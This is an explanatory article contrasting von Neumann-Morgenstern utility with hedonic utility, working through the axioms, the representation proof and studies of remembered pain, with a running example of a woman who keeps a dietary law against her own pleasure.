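# Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility and hedonic utility: preferences over world states when moral and religious convictions count

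## The two meanings of utility

In decision theory, the study of how to choose consistently, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers more. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the standard version, now called von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utility, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In moral philosophy, utility has the older meaning of pleasure and the absence of pain. Writers who want to be clear call this hedonic or experienced utility. The two kinds of utility give the same ranking for many everyday choices, but they differ when someone keeps to a moral or religious conviction even though it makes her less comfortable.

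Suppose Sara keeps a dietary law. One evening she can eat a plain meal that the law permits, eat nothing, or eat a forbidden meal that she would enjoy. Her pleasure over the whole evening would be 5 out of 10 with the plain meal, 2 with no meal and 8 with the forbidden meal. She still prefers the plain meal to both alternatives, and she would rather go hungry than eat the forbidden meal.

| Outcome | Pleasure (out of 10) | Place by pleasure | Place by Sara's preferences |
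|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted plain meal | 5 | second | first |
| No meal | 2 | third | second |
| Forbidden meal | 8 | first | third |

The 8 already includes the effect of any guilt Sara would feel afterwards. By stipulation, the forbidden meal would give her the more pleasant evening even with that guilt, and she still doesn't want it. So she isn't keeping the law for the sake of pleasure, although some people may keep such laws to avoid the unpleasantness of remorse.

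### From pleasure to preference

In plain English "utility" means usefulness, as in the Australian "ute", a useful vehicle (John Broome, *'Utility'*, 1999). Jeremy Bentham, who first set out utilitarianism clearly, narrowed the word to one kind of usefulness in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He defined utility as the property in an object that tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", or to prevent their opposites, and said that for his purposes these all came to the same thing. Strictly, then, utility was the tendency of a thing, such as a loaf or a law, to produce pleasure, rather than the pleasure itself.

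Bentham also claimed that pain and pleasure determine both what people ought to do and what they will do. The second claim explains how he could use one word for both meanings of utility. If everyone always pursues pleasure, ranking options by pleasure and ranking them by preference give the same result, and nobody like Sara exists. Bentham foresaw that some people would deny that pleasure governs them, but he thought they would deny it only in words.

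The economist William Stanley Jevons brought Bentham's definition of utility into economics in the 1870s and declared that it fitted the subject perfectly. According to Broome, later economists stopped using the word for an object's tendency to produce good and began using it for the good itself. A person's "utility" came to mean how much good she received rather than how useful she was.

Nobody had a sound way to measure this quantity. An economist who sees a shopper choose tea over coffee learns that she prefers tea, but not how much more pleasure it will give her. The order of people's preferences turned out to be enough to explain demand and prices, so economists rebuilt their theory on preferences. The historian of economics Ivan Moscati dates this "ordinal revolution" to 1900–1950, while Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, dates the reformulation to the 1930s and 1940s. Quiggin writes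 that it seemed at the time to have removed the link with utilitarianism once and for all.

Economists were left with preferences. To prefer A to B is to consider A more desirable or more worth choosing, which is roughly the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. According to the same entry, some economists equate a person's preferences with her choices or her dispositions to choose, while most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains her choices. If Sara gives in and eats the forbidden meal, the first view makes it hard to deny that she preferred it, whereas on the second she may have acted against her preference. The second view suits convictions better, because people sometimes fail to live up to them.

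Sara ranks outcomes. An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the person cares about. "A good hot dinner" is not an outcome for Sara, because it leaves out whether the law permits the dinner.

A ranking of outcomes gives an ordinal scale, on which only the order of the numbers is meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the stock example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness. Talc has a 1 and topaz an 8 because topaz scratches talc, but this doesn't mean topaz is eight times as hard. Similarly, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit Sara's preferences over the three meals, but 100, 99 and −5,000 fit them equally well.

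### How gambles brought the numbers back

Ordinal numbers are not enough to value options that involve chance. Decision theorists call such an option a lottery, meaning a set of outcomes with known probabilities. An obvious way to value a lottery is to calculate its expected value by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how this fails with ordinal numbers. One lottery gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first ranks higher, with an expected value of 3 against 2.5. But an ordinal scale records only the order of the outcomes, so the 5 can be relabeled as a 10. The second lottery then has an expected value of 5 and ranks higher, even though the person's preferences haven't changed.

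The idea of averaging something other than money was much older. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli considered a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper may not, so the same prize must be worth different amounts to them. Bernoulli, writing in Latin, called this worth *emolumentum*. Histories often report his word as "utility", which comes from the English translation of 1954. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, considers this a bad translation and would have used "good", "benefit" or "wellbeing". Bernoulli's theory lost favour once economists had turned to preferences alone. *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (Moscati, 2023) reports that few economists still supported it by the early 1940s.

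Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences, including preferences between lotteries, rather than from a measured quantity to be averaged. They used the lotteries to find out how far apart outcomes are in utility. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. To find out whether the step from milk to coffee is bigger than the step from coffee to tea, we can offer her a choice between coffee for certain and a 50–50 lottery between tea and milk. If she prefers the coffee, then coffee lies more than halfway up from milk to tea, so the step from milk to coffee is bigger.

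Varying the odds gives an actual number. Raise the chance of tea until she no longer minds which of the two she gets, and suppose this happens at a chance of 3/4. Write *u* for utility and *p* for that probability. Then

*p* = [*u*(coffee) − *u*(milk)] / [*u*(tea) − *u*(milk)] = 3/4,

which puts coffee three quarters of the way up. With milk at 0 and tea at 1, coffee is at 0.75. With milk at 1 and tea at 5, coffee is at 4. Both sets of numbers describe the same person, and anyone may pass from the first to the second by multiplying by 4 and adding 1.

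Scales of this kind are called interval scales (economists also say "cardinal"). Their zero and unit are arbitrary, but the ratio of two differences is the same whatever zero and unit are chosen. On the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, for example, a rise of ten degrees is twice a rise of five, although a day at 20 °C is not twice as warm as a day at 10 °C in any useful sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also compared utility to heat. They pointed out that physics, too, began with only the feeling that one body is warmer than another, and that it would have been rash to conclude then that heat could never have numbers.

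Von Neumann and Morgenstern listed conditions on preferences, called axioms, under which numerical utilities exist, and added the full proof in the 1947 second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They acknowledged that they had "practically defined numerical utility" as the thing for which averaging by probability is legitimate. Economists took a few years to accept expected utility theory. According to *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016), Paul Samuelson began as a severe critic, but from the early 1950s until about 1990 it dominated the economics of individual choice under risk.

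Numerical utility had returned, unfortunately under its old name, and von Neumann and Morgenstern did little to prevent the confusion. To keep their game theory simple, they assumed that everyone is after money, and treated money as identical with whatever "satisfaction" or "utility" each person desires. Their derivation of the numbers does not depend on that assumption. It uses a ranking of outcomes and lotteries, whether that ranking comes from appetite, ambition or scripture.

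### What Sara maximises

Suppose the plain meal has run out and Sara goes to bed hungry. Somebody remarks that she has maximised her utility.

If utility means pleasure, the remark is false, because she chose an option that rated 2 when she could have had one that rated 8. The remark is true, almost trivially, if utility is a record of preference. Her preferences can be recorded as 3 for the permitted meal, 2 for no meal and 1 for the forbidden meal, and she chose the option with the higher number of the two available to her. Economists define one thing as having greater utility than another exactly when the person prefers it, so, as Broome observes, her preferences maximise her utility by definition.

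Under this definition, "no meal" has the higher number because Sara already prefers it, and the number need not measure any feeling of satisfaction. Nor does Sara have to do any arithmetic. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) writes in *If We Succeed* that an agent whose preferences meet the conditions "can be viewed as having" a utility function.

For three outcomes without any risk, the second sense of the remark is nearly empty, since any ranking that covers all three and doesn't run in a circle satisfies it. It has more content once lotteries are included, because a single set of numbers must then fit every gamble that Sara would accept or refuse, including gambles in which a dish has a small chance of containing forbidden food. A person's preferences can fail that test, so "Sara maximises her expected VNM utility" may be true but doesn't have to be. Von Neumann and Morgenstern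 answered the charge of tautology in a similar way. They argued that force and mass also enter physics as definitions, and that experience bears on them only through the theories that physicists build with them.

In *The Ambiguity of "Utility"*, the economist David Friedman instead distinguishes the philosopher's utility, which concerns how people should act, from the economist's, which concerns how they will act. This isn't quite right for decision theory, where philosophers also defend expected utility as an account of how one *should* choose, given one's preferences. For Sara, the difference that matters is whether the numbers represent her preferences or her happiness. Friedman adds that we expect people to choose what makes them happy. Anyone who accepts this can confuse the two meanings without noticing, but the expectation fails for people like Sara.

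Well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it, is a third concept. Bentham equated it with pleasure. Others think that a life can go well through friendship, knowledge or faithfulness to a law, even when these bring little pleasure. Sara's hungry evening might be good or bad for her, and we can't tell which from her pleasure score of 2 or her preference. Broome would like people to stop using "utility" to mean a person's good. He argues that we already have the words "good" and "wellbeing", and that philosophers who adopted this usage from economists also adopted the mistakes that come with it.

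### Utility theory and utilitarianism

Having a utility function does not make someone a utilitarian, though the similar names often lead people to suppose it does. Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* defines utilitarianism as the moral doctrine that one should do whatever will bring about the greatest amount of good. Bentham meant everyone's good. He called the community a fictitious body and took its interest to be the sum of its members' interests. VNM utility theory deals with one person at a time and does not specify what she ought to care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that her preferences need not be selfish. For example, a man may prefer to die rather than let his child die, and this preference is consistent with expected utility theory.

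A utilitarian can have a VNM utility function, which would rise with the total happiness of everyone. An egoist's would rise with his own comfort, and Sara's falls when she breaks her law. She can reject utilitarianism entirely and still have preferences as orderly as anyone's.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also criticised the utilitarian slogan "the greatest possible good for the greatest possible number" as self-contradictory, arguing that nobody can maximise two or more functions at once. This seems a fair objection to the slogan, but it does not apply to Bentham's actual definition, because a sum of interests is a single quantity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that someone who has a weighted average in mind need only state it.

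But VNM utilities alone don't give a meaningful total across people. Say a canteen must pick one of two menus. Sara's utilities are 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and a colleague's are 0 and 2, so the second menu has the higher total, 2 to 1. The interval scale allows Sara's numbers to be multiplied by ten, which leaves her preferences over the menus and all lotteries between them unchanged. But the first menu now has the higher total, 10 to 2. The result depends on the choice of unit, which her preferences don't determine. Von Neumann and Morgenstern said more than once that their method gives no basis for comparing one person's utility with another's, so adding Sara's numbers to her colleague's requires a further argument for a common unit.

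## The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and what they prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which patterns of preference over gambles fit a single set of numbers. The standard form of their answer is now four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) and a theorem that a person's preferences satisfy all four exactly when some set of numbers fits every choice she would make.

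The axioms concern lotteries over a finite list of outcomes. A lottery *p* gives each outcome *x* a probability *p*(*x*), and these probabilities add up to 1. A certain outcome counts as a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. Two lotteries *p* and *r* can be combined into a third, the mixture *αp* + (1 − *α*)*r*, which leads to *p* with probability *α* and to *r* otherwise. Suppose *p* gives Sara a permitted meal with probability 0.8 and no meal otherwise, while *r* gives her no meal for certain. Mixing them half and half gives her the permitted meal with probability 0.4 and no meal with probability 0.6. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that she cares only about these final probabilities, and not about how many random steps produced them.

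The notation *p* ≽ *q* means that she ranks *p* at least as high as *q*. If *p* ≽ *q* but not *q* ≽ *p*, she strictly prefers *p*, written *p* ≻ *q*. If both hold, she is indifferent, written *p* ∼ *q*.

### The four axioms

Completeness means that she can compare any two lotteries:

for all *p* and *q*, either *p* ≽ *q* or *q* ≽ *p* (or both).

Sara can either go without dinner or eat a soup that has a one-in-twenty chance of containing forbidden stock. If her preferences are complete, she prefers one of these options or finds them equally good. She violates the axiom if she can't compare them, which is different from being indifferent. If she is indifferent between two dinners, adding a slightly better dessert to one will make her prefer it. If she can't compare them, she may still be unable to choose after the dessert is added.

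Comparisons get harder as the options grow less alike. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and it's questionable whether anyone must be able to rank these. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also had doubts about completeness. They thought a theory without it was possible, but utility would then be a list of several numbers instead of one, and they left this aside as more complicated and less satisfactory.

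Transitivity rules out circles:

if *p* ≽ *q* and *q* ≽ *r*, then *p* ≽ *r*.

Sara ranks the permitted meal above no meal and no meal above the forbidden one, so she must also rank the permitted meal above the forbidden one, and she does. People's preferences can form a circle when they change their standard between comparisons. A car buyer might prefer B to A because it is faster, C to B because it is safer, and A to C because it is prettier. No numbers could represent his preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than itself.

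For continuity, take three lotteries in order of preference. Some mixture of the top one and the bottom one is exactly as good as the one in the middle:

if *p* ≽ *q* ≽ *r*, there is an *α* from 0 to 1 such that *αp* + (1 − *α*)*r* ∼ *q*.

Sara ranks going hungry between the permitted meal and the forbidden one. Suppose she can either go hungry or take a gamble that gives her the permitted meal with probability *α* and the forbidden meal otherwise. She prefers the gamble if it is sure to produce the permitted meal, and she prefers to go hungry if it is sure to produce the forbidden one. Under the axiom, there must be some *α* in between at which she is indifferent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern explained that a prize, however attractive, has as little influence as one likes once its chance is small enough, and they held the same for things a person wants to avoid. Someone with Sara's ranking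 who refuses every risk of forbidden food, however small, breaks this axiom. She prefers going hungry at every *α* below 1 and prefers the permitted meal she is sure to get at *α* = 1, so no *α* makes her indifferent.

Independence concerns lotteries that share a part. For all *p*, *q* and *r*, and for every *α* above 0 and up to 1,

*p* ≽ *q* if and only if *αp* + (1 − *α*)*r* ≽ *αq* + (1 − *α*)*r*.

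Suppose Sara's host tosses a coin. On tails everyone gets fruit, and on heads Sara gets whichever dinner she named beforehand. If she prefers the plain meal to no meal, she will name the plain meal, since the fruit comes on tails whatever she names. Sara never eats the fruit with the dinner, because the coin lands on only one side. The fruit therefore can't make a dinner more appealing in the way that lemon can lead someone who prefers coffee to choose tea. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed this point because it removes the usual reason for thinking that one item changes the value of another.

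The "if and only if" matters because an axiom that runs only from the plain comparison to the mixed one allows some preferences that no utility function fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the axiom in this one-directional form. Imagine a man who faces only two outcomes, winning and losing. He is indifferent between all lotteries that give him some chance of winning, whether one in a million or certain, and he prefers all of them to a certain loss. His preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and they satisfy the one-directional axiom. But no utility function fits them, because any *u* that puts winning above losing gives a certain win a higher expected utility than a one-in-a-million chance, and he is indifferent between the two.

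The backward direction rules out his preferences. He is indifferent between a certain win and an even chance of winning. The certain win is a half-and-half mixture of a win with a win, and the even chance is a half-and-half mixture of a loss with a win. Both mixtures share a half chance of a win, so the backward direction requires him to be indifferent between the other halves, a win and a loss, which he isn't.

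Von Neumann and Morgenstern's list contains no axiom called independence. They treated two prospects as the same utility whenever a person is indifferent between them, so they could substitute one for the other in a mixture without further argument.

### From preferences to numbers

According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, giving each outcome a number, such that for any two lotteries *p* and *q*

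*p* ≽ *q* if and only if Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*) ≥ Σ *q*(*x*)*u*(*x*).

The sum on the left is the expected utility of *p*: multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up.

The quick half of the proof assumes that such a *u* exists and derives the axioms. Any two numbers can be compared, and if *a* ≥ *b* and *b* ≥ *c*, then *a* ≥ *c*, so completeness and transitivity hold. The expected utility of a mixture is the same mixture of the two expected utilities. Mixing *r* into both *p* and *q* therefore shrinks the gap between their expected utilities by the factor *α* and never reverses it, which gives independence. Continuity holds because, as *α* rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's expected utility moves linearly from *r*'s to *p*'s and passes *q*'s on the way.

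The other half is harder because it has to construct the numbers from preferences alone. The first step is to find a best and a worst outcome, which must exist when there are finitely many outcomes and the ranking is complete and transitive (ties don't matter). If the person is indifferent between these two, every outcome gets the number 0 and the construction is finished. For Sara, the best outcome is the permitted meal and the worst is the forbidden one.

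Independence implies that, in gambles between only the best and the worst outcome, a bigger chance of the best one is always better. For example, Sara prefers an 80% chance of the permitted meal, with the forbidden meal otherwise, to getting the forbidden meal for certain. A 60% chance is equivalent to playing the 80% gamble three times out of four and getting the forbidden meal the rest of the time. By independence, Sara would prefer to play the 80% gamble in that remaining quarter too, which would give her an 80% chance overall. She therefore prefers the 80% chance to the 60% chance, and the same reasoning works for any two chances.

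Next, suppose a gamble gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst outcome otherwise. By continuity, for any outcome *x* there is some *p* at which the person is indifferent between the gamble and *x*. There is only one such *p*, because a higher one would make the gamble better than *x* and a lower one would make it worse. The utility *u*(*x*) is that probability, so the best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

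This method, called the standard gamble, is how we placed coffee three quarters of the way from milk to tea. It can be used in interviews as well as in proofs. Suppose an interviewer offers Sara a gamble between the permitted meal and the forbidden meal, and varies the chance of the permitted meal until she is indifferent between the gamble and going hungry. If this happens at 90%, then *u*(no meal) = 0.9.

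The last step turns every lottery into a gamble between best and worst. Suppose an unreliable kitchen will give Sara the permitted meal with probability 0.5, nothing with probability 0.3 and the forbidden meal with probability 0.2. She is indifferent between no meal and the 90% gamble, so by independence she doesn't mind if the kitchen offers her that gamble wherever it would have given her nothing. Only two outcomes are then left, and her total chance of the permitted meal is

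0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.77,

which is also the expected utility of the original lottery. With a longer list of outcomes one makes the replacements one at a time, and the total chance of the best outcome comes to Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*).

Any other lottery reduces to a chance of the best outcome in the same way, and the person prefers the lottery with the larger chance, which completes the proof. For instance, a rival kitchen gives Sara the permitted meal with probability 0.2, nothing with probability 0.7 and the forbidden meal with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.83. She prefers the rival, although it is much less likely to feed her.

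The formula uses a weighted average because a utility on this scale is itself a probability, and the chance of a chance is found by multiplying. The proof doesn't need to assume that people take averages. Von Neumann and Morgenstern still asked, "Have we not shown too much?" They wondered whether the axioms implicitly excluded the pleasure or displeasure that some people take in gambling itself, and thought that the assumption about two-stage lotteries came closest to excluding it. For example, a roulette player who prefers two spins to one at the same final odds violates that assumption.

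Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, also wrote out the proof in Lean 4, a program that checks each step of an argument, following the same route through best and worst outcomes, indifference probabilities and substitution. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but can't guarantee that the right axioms were entered. Li's continuity axiom seems to contain a mistake. It requires some mixture of *p* and *r* to be strictly better than *q* whenever *p* ≽ *q* ≽ *r* and *p* ≻ *r*. If *q* is *p* itself, mixing *p* with something worse would have to improve it, which contradicts independence. So the axioms as printed hold only for a person who is indifferent between all lotteries. Requiring *p* ≻ *q* ≻ *r* removes the contradiction, and the proof above avoids it by using the indifference form of continuity.

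Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, had already published a proof checked in Isabelle, another program of this kind. Parsert's code, in *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, uses the two-way form of the independence axiom.

### Which comparisons mean something

Sara's numbers run from 0 to 1 only because the proof puts the ends there. Suppose another function *v* also fits her preferences. Each outcome *x* is exactly as good as a gamble with chance *u*(*x*) of the best outcome, so *v* must give the two the same expected value:

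*v*(*x*) = *u*(*x*)*v*(best) + [1 − *u*(*x*)]*v*(worst).

If *a* is *v*(best) − *v*(worst), which is positive, and *b* is *v*(worst), the equation becomes *v*(*x*) = *au*(*x*) + *b*. Any two scales for the same person therefore differ only in their zero and their unit. Conversely, any positive *a* and any *b* give a scale that represents the person's preferences, because rescaling and shifting the numbers in this way never changes which of two lotteries has the higher expected utility.

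We can see what stays the same under a change of scale by multiplying Sara's numbers by 100 and subtracting 100. This puts the permitted meal at 0, no meal at −10 and the forbidden meal at −100.

| Claim about Sara | Scale from 0 to 1 | Scale from −100 to 0 | Meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers no meal to the forbidden meal | 0.9 > 0 | −10 > −100 | yes |
| She prefers no meal to an 80% chance of the permitted meal, otherwise the forbidden one | 0.9 > 0.8 | −10 > −20 | yes |
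| The step from the forbidden meal to no meal is nine times the step from no meal to the permitted meal | 0.9 against 0.1 | 90 against 10 | yes |
| No meal is 90% as good as the permitted meal | 0.9 ÷ 1 | −10 ÷ 0 | no |
| No meal is a bad outcome, below zero | above zero | below zero | no |

The essay *Pinpointing Utility* compares any meaningless use of utility numbers to a type error in programming, such as adding a date to a name. In one of its examples, a day as a whale is 500 tasty sandwiches better than a normal day. This comparison is meaningful because it is a ratio of two differences. It means the person would be indifferent between a normal day plus a sandwich for certain and a 1-in-500 chance of a day as a whale, with a normal day otherwise.

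She might still refuse to swap her day as a whale for 500 sandwiches. The unit is the step from a day without a sandwich to a day with one, and she would be sick of sandwiches long before the five-hundredth. Utilities belong to whole outcomes, and the axioms don't justify calculating the utility of a day by adding up the utilities of the things in it. They also don't justify adding the utilities of two people, as the canteen example showed.

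### Sara's choices

A friend offers Sara an unlabelled meal from a kitchen where 95% of the meals are permitted. Its expected utility is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Going without has a utility of 0.9, so she eats. If only 80% of the meals were permitted, the expected utility would be 0.8 and she would refuse. These calculations treat eating a forbidden meal by mistake as the same outcome as eating one knowingly. If her law excuses honest mistakes, these are different outcomes for her and need separate utilities.

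Someone who cared only about pleasure would choose differently. The permitted meal rated 5 for pleasure, the forbidden one 8, and no meal 2. A meal with a 95% chance of being permitted therefore has an expected pleasure of 5.15, and one with an 80% chance has an expected pleasure of 5.6. This person would accept either meal rather than go hungry, and would prefer the riskier one.

Sara's two answers follow directly from the 90% cutoff she gave the interviewer, but we can also use it to predict other kinds of choices. Suppose she can either eat the unlabelled 95% meal or walk across town to a restaurant that serves only permitted food but may be closed, in which case she gets nothing. If the restaurant is open with probability 0.6, the walk is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, more than the meal's 0.95, so she goes. If it is open with probability 0.4, the walk is worth only 0.94, so she eats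 the meal.

She should change her mind at exactly one half. If she insists she would walk even at 0.4, and also stands by her answer to the interviewer, her preferences break at least one axiom and no *u* fits them all. So the theory can be wrong about a person even though its numbers come from that person's own preferences.

Adding outcomes to the list would change Sara's utilities but not the preferences they represent. Suppose the list now includes a permitted feast, which she ranks above everything else, and she is indifferent between the plain permitted meal and a gamble with an 80% chance of the feast and a 20% chance of the forbidden meal. With the feast at 1 and the forbidden meal still at 0, the plain meal drops to 0.8 and no meal to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. She still accepts the 95% meal and refuses the 80% meal.

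### What *u* doesn't explain or restrict

Sara refuses the 80% meal because she believes in the law and thinks breaking it is much worse than a night of hunger, not because the meal's expected utility is too low. The 0.9 came from her own answer about a gamble, so it can't also be her reason for giving that answer. It measures how much worse she thinks a breach is, in terms of the risks she would run, and other people can use it to work out what she will do in other situations.

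The probabilities come from outside as well. Sara took the 95% from the kitchen's record and didn't have to estimate it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probability as long-run frequency, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their probabilities as objective chances. Most real choices don't come with probabilities like these. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, a mountaineer has good weather statistics for her region but still has to judge whether they apply to today's climb. For such cases, Leonard Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that if a person's preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine both her probabilities and her utilities. His axioms are more elaborate, and Sara's example doesn't need them.

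The axioms leave open a person's attitude to monetary risk as well as her values. Someone with savings of $1,000 may refuse to stake them on a 20% chance of $10,000, although the gamble is worth $2,000 on average. Her preferences can still satisfy the axioms, as long as *u*($1,000) is more than a fifth of the way from *u*($0) to *u*($10,000).

People with very different aims can obey the axioms, whether or not a reasonable person has to. The pleasure-seeker from the previous example could have utilities proportional to pleasure, with 1 for the forbidden meal, 0.5 for the permitted meal and 0 for no meal. A hermit who wants an empty plate every night, and cares nothing for the law or his own comfort, could satisfy all four axioms just as Sara does.

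## Hedonic utility and choices made against it

Sara's pleasure scores of 5, 2 and 8 each cover a whole evening, but she feels pleasure and discomfort moment by moment. Ranking her evenings by pleasure requires a rule for turning the moments into a total. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin proposed such a rule in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). They call the pleasantness or painfulness of a single moment its instant utility. The total utility of an episode is the sum of its instant utilities, and its remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges it to have been.

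All of these are kinds of experienced utility, their term for hedonic utility. They contrast it with decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. VNM utility is a kind of decision utility. One of their examples is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him painfully whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

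### Adding up the moments

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) explain total pain using a course of painful daily injections. If the difference between suffering nine injections and seven is just the pain of two injections, then we are adding up pain over time.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin worked out what such a sum requires. Adding a stretch of time that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant must leave the total unchanged, so the scale needs a neutral point, which they set at zero. Making any moment more pleasant must never lower the total. And if we replace one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total, the whole must improve, whatever comes before and after it. They proved that total utility meets these conditions exactly when it ranks episodes by

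∫ *v*(*h*(*t*)) d*t*,

where *h*(*t*) is the instant utility at time *t*, and *v* is a function that never falls as *h* rises and is zero at the neutral point. The formula needs *v* because the conditions assume only that we can put moments in order of pleasantness. If we can also compare differences, so that the step from 2 to 4 is as big as the step from 6 to 8, we can drop *v* and take the area under the curve.

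Suppose Sara's evening lasts four hours. With the forbidden meal, she would spend two hours at 10 and then, as guilt set in, two hours at 6, for a total of 32 and an average of 8. The plain meal gives four hours at 5, a total of 20, and the hungry evening gives four hours at 2, a total of 8. Since the evenings are equally long, moving the neutral point wouldn't change their order. But if the plain dinner went on for an extra hour at 2, we would need to know whether a 2 is mildly pleasant or mildly unpleasant to say whether that hour made the evening better.

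One objection to counting each stretch of time separately is that earlier activities affect how much people enjoy later ones. A strenuous walk, for example, is more enjoyable after a morning at a computer than after a morning of tennis. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the morning's effect shows up in how the walk feels, so the record of instant utility already includes it. This is a reasonable answer, but it requires a demanding measurement that captures everything the person feels.

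Real measurements of hedonic utility may leave out some feelings. A patient who rates her pain during an examination may also feel fear, hope or curiosity, which a pain scale can miss. Bentham counted the pleasures of piety, which come from believing oneself in God's favour, separately from the pleasures of the senses, although he thought both could go on one scale. If we asked Sara how much she was enjoying her dinner, she might tell us only about the food.

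It's also hard to say where an episode ends. If the forbidden meal would make Sara uneasy at the next religious holiday, a total for the evening leaves that out. A total over a longer period would include more of these effects, but only one for her whole life would be sure to include them all, and nobody has a way to measure that.

Kahneman and colleagues say their theory applies where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant standard, so they don't claim that pleasure is all that matters. Most people would probably accept experienced utility as a relevant standard for a brief medical procedure. Sara doesn't accept it for dinner, so even a perfect record of her pleasure wouldn't settle what she should eat.

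### What Sara gives up

When Sara refused the unlabelled meal with an 80% chance of being permitted, she gave up 3.6 points of expected pleasure, since the meal offered an average of 5.6 and going hungry offered 2. Even a very cautious person who cared only about having a pleasant evening would accept the meal, because its least pleasant outcome, a permitted dinner and an evening at 5, is still better than going hungry. So either Sara is wrong about how the evenings would feel, or she cares about something besides pleasure. Psychologists and economists have found evidence of both in other people's choices.

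### Choosing more pain by mistake

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, gave 32 male students two painful trials. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15 °C, which still hurt, but usually less. Half the students did the short trial first. All the students reported their discomfort throughout both trials on a dial from 0 to 14.

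The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. The long trial contained everything in the short one plus another half-minute of pain, so anyone trying to minimise pain should have chosen the short one. But 22 of the 32 chose the long trial. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people did the same.

Most of the students chose the long trial because people remember an episode mainly by its worst and last moments and give little weight to how long it lasted. For 21 of the students, discomfort fell clearly as the water warmed, from an average of 8.5 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at 90 seconds. If we take 8.5 as the worst moment of both trials, the average of the worst and last moments is 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. Of these 21 students, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 students felt little or no improvement, so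 their averages for the two trials were about the same. Six of them chose the short trial and five chose the long one.

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake, with good reason. No student mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Most said, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, although on average they correctly judged that it had lasted longer. One student compared the durations after choosing and muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. In other experiments, people who saw the pain records of a long and a short trial side by side almost always chose the one with less pain.

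The pattern seen with cold water also appeared among patients who had a colonoscopy at a Toronto hospital. Their later ratings of the pain correlated at 0.67 with the average of the pain at its worst and last moments, but at only 0.03 with the length of the procedure. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis of such studies, found a large effect of the worst and last moments and almost none of duration. It also found that the average over the whole episode predicted people's judgements about as well as the worst and last moments did. So the neglect of duration seems better established than the special importance of the peak and the end.

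These results raise the question of whether doctors should prolong a procedure with milder pain when this would make it less unpleasant to remember. In a randomised trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, leaving the instrument in place for about an extra minute improved their ratings of the procedure. *More pain or less?* (Broome, 1996) treats this as a moral problem, because the patient suffers more but judges the whole procedure less bad. *Preferring more pain to less* (Perrett, 1999) argues that it isn't a serious ethical dilemma.

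Someone could refuse forbidden food because of the same kind of mistake. A man who enjoyed a forbidden dinner for three hours but felt terrible for the last ten minutes might remember it as unpleasant and never repeat it. He makes the same choice as Sara, but a record of how he felt during the evening might change his mind. Sara already accepts that the forbidden meal would be more pleasant, so a record like that wouldn't change her choice.

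### Knowingly choosing less happiness

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, looked for people who choose one option while predicting that another would make them happier. They put hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and Cornell students. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 with 6 hours. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

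The two answers agreed 83% of the time. When they disagreed, the disagreements mostly ran in one direction.

| Choice and respondents | Expected more happiness from the first but chose the second | Expected more happiness from the second but chose the first |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income (Denver) | 12% | 1% |
| Interesting work or a practical career (Cornell) | 35% | 3% |
| A concert or a birthday (Cornell) | 15% | 7% |
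| A concert or a duty (Denver) | 7% | 12% |
| An apple or an orange (Cornell) | 3% | 2% |

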